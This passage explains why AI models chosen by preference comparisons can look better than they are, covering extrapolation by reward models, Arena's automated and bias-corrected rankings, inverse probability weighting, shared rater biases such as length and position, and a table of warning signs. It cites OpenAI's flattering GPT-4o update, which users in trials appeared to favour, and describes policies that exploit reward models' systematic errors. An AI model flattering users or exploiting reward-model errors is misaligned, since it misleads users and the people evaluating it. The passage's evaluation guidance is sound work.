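*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, the source of the refugee simulation, shows why a developer can't avoid the expense of human comparisons by checking the winner with a second preference model trained on separate data. The researchers analyse both the pull towards default predictions and misspecification, which means that no setting of the model's parameters can match the truth.

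For example, suppose the true quality of an answer of L hundred words is 6L − L². Quality peaks at 9 for 300-word answers and falls to 0 at 600 words. The developer fits a straight line to answers of between 100 and 300 words. The best line is 3.67 + 2L, which is never off by more than 0.67 within that range. But it predicts a quality of 15.7 for a policy that writes 600-word answers. A second line fitted to separate data also predicts 15.7. The two predictions get closer with more data, so their agreement is no evidence that either is right.

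A neural network is far more flexible than a straight line, but it too has to extrapolate when the winner behaves unlike anything in the comparisons. This also limits automated checks such as Arena's AutoEval. To estimate a ranking cheaply, Arena generates each model's responses to new, real prompts and uses a reward model's preferences in place of human votes. But if a developer had picked a checkpoint with the same reward model, new prompts would correct for luck in the original comparisons but not for the reward model's systematic errors.

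The mistake is common. The researchers found 55 papers from the past decade in the leading journal *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven decisions, and 53 of them measured those gains with a model's predictions.

Having people judge the winner's own responses avoids the problem, because nothing has to be extrapolated. If even a test deployment would be too risky, old records can sometimes replace new comparisons. Suppose an earlier system chose one of four options at random for each user. The developer keeps the cases where the winner would have made the same choice and counts each one four times. This method, called inverse probability weighting, needs no model of the outcomes, but it uses only about a quarter of the records. It is practical with four options but not with free-form text, because the old system will almost never have written exactly what the winner would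 write.

#### Raters who are wrong in the same way twice

Human judges can also repeat their errors. Suppose two policies are equally good, but one writes longer answers and wins 55% of comparisons because raters like length. A hold-out test with 780 comparisons would wrongly indicate that it is better 80% of the time, and a test with 7,800 would do so almost every time. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update had this kind of support, since users in its trial seemed to like it.

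Some biases can be measured and removed. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into battles between two randomly chosen models. It found that these votes favoured the response on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry fit. With the position term, the chance of A beating B depends on s(A) − s(B) plus an allowance for A's position. This works because a response's position is unrelated to its quality. Length is harder to adjust for because longer answers are sometimes better, so removing the bias may also remove some credit for real quality.

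Training on data from the raters' own population can make this worse. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from 0 to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena points out that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show what human voters would do. If voters responded the same way, fresh votes on the same site would confirm the gain without showing whether it helps anyone elsewhere.

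Finding a shared bias takes a different kind of evidence, such as judgments from experts with more time, automatic fact checks, or a count of how often users come back with the same problem. The developer should plan for some of this before launch, because the hold-out test won't reveal the bias.

### Warning signs

| What the developer sees | Likely fault | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| People rate the winner lower on fresh prompts than during selection, and the drop shrinks when selection uses more data | Luck in selection | Use the fresh result, and score candidates on more prompts next time |
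| Preference models trained on separate data agree about the winner, but people who see its responses don't | A shared error in the models | Collect human comparisons of the winner's behaviour and retrain |
| Both groups of raters like the winner, but experts or fact checks don't, or the lead vanishes between responses of similar length | A bias the raters share | Change the instructions or the raters, or measure outcomes directly |
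| The winner passes the hold-out test but does worse after launch | The deployed policy or the users' prompts differ from those in the test | Confirm that the policy is identical, then repeat the test on current prompts |
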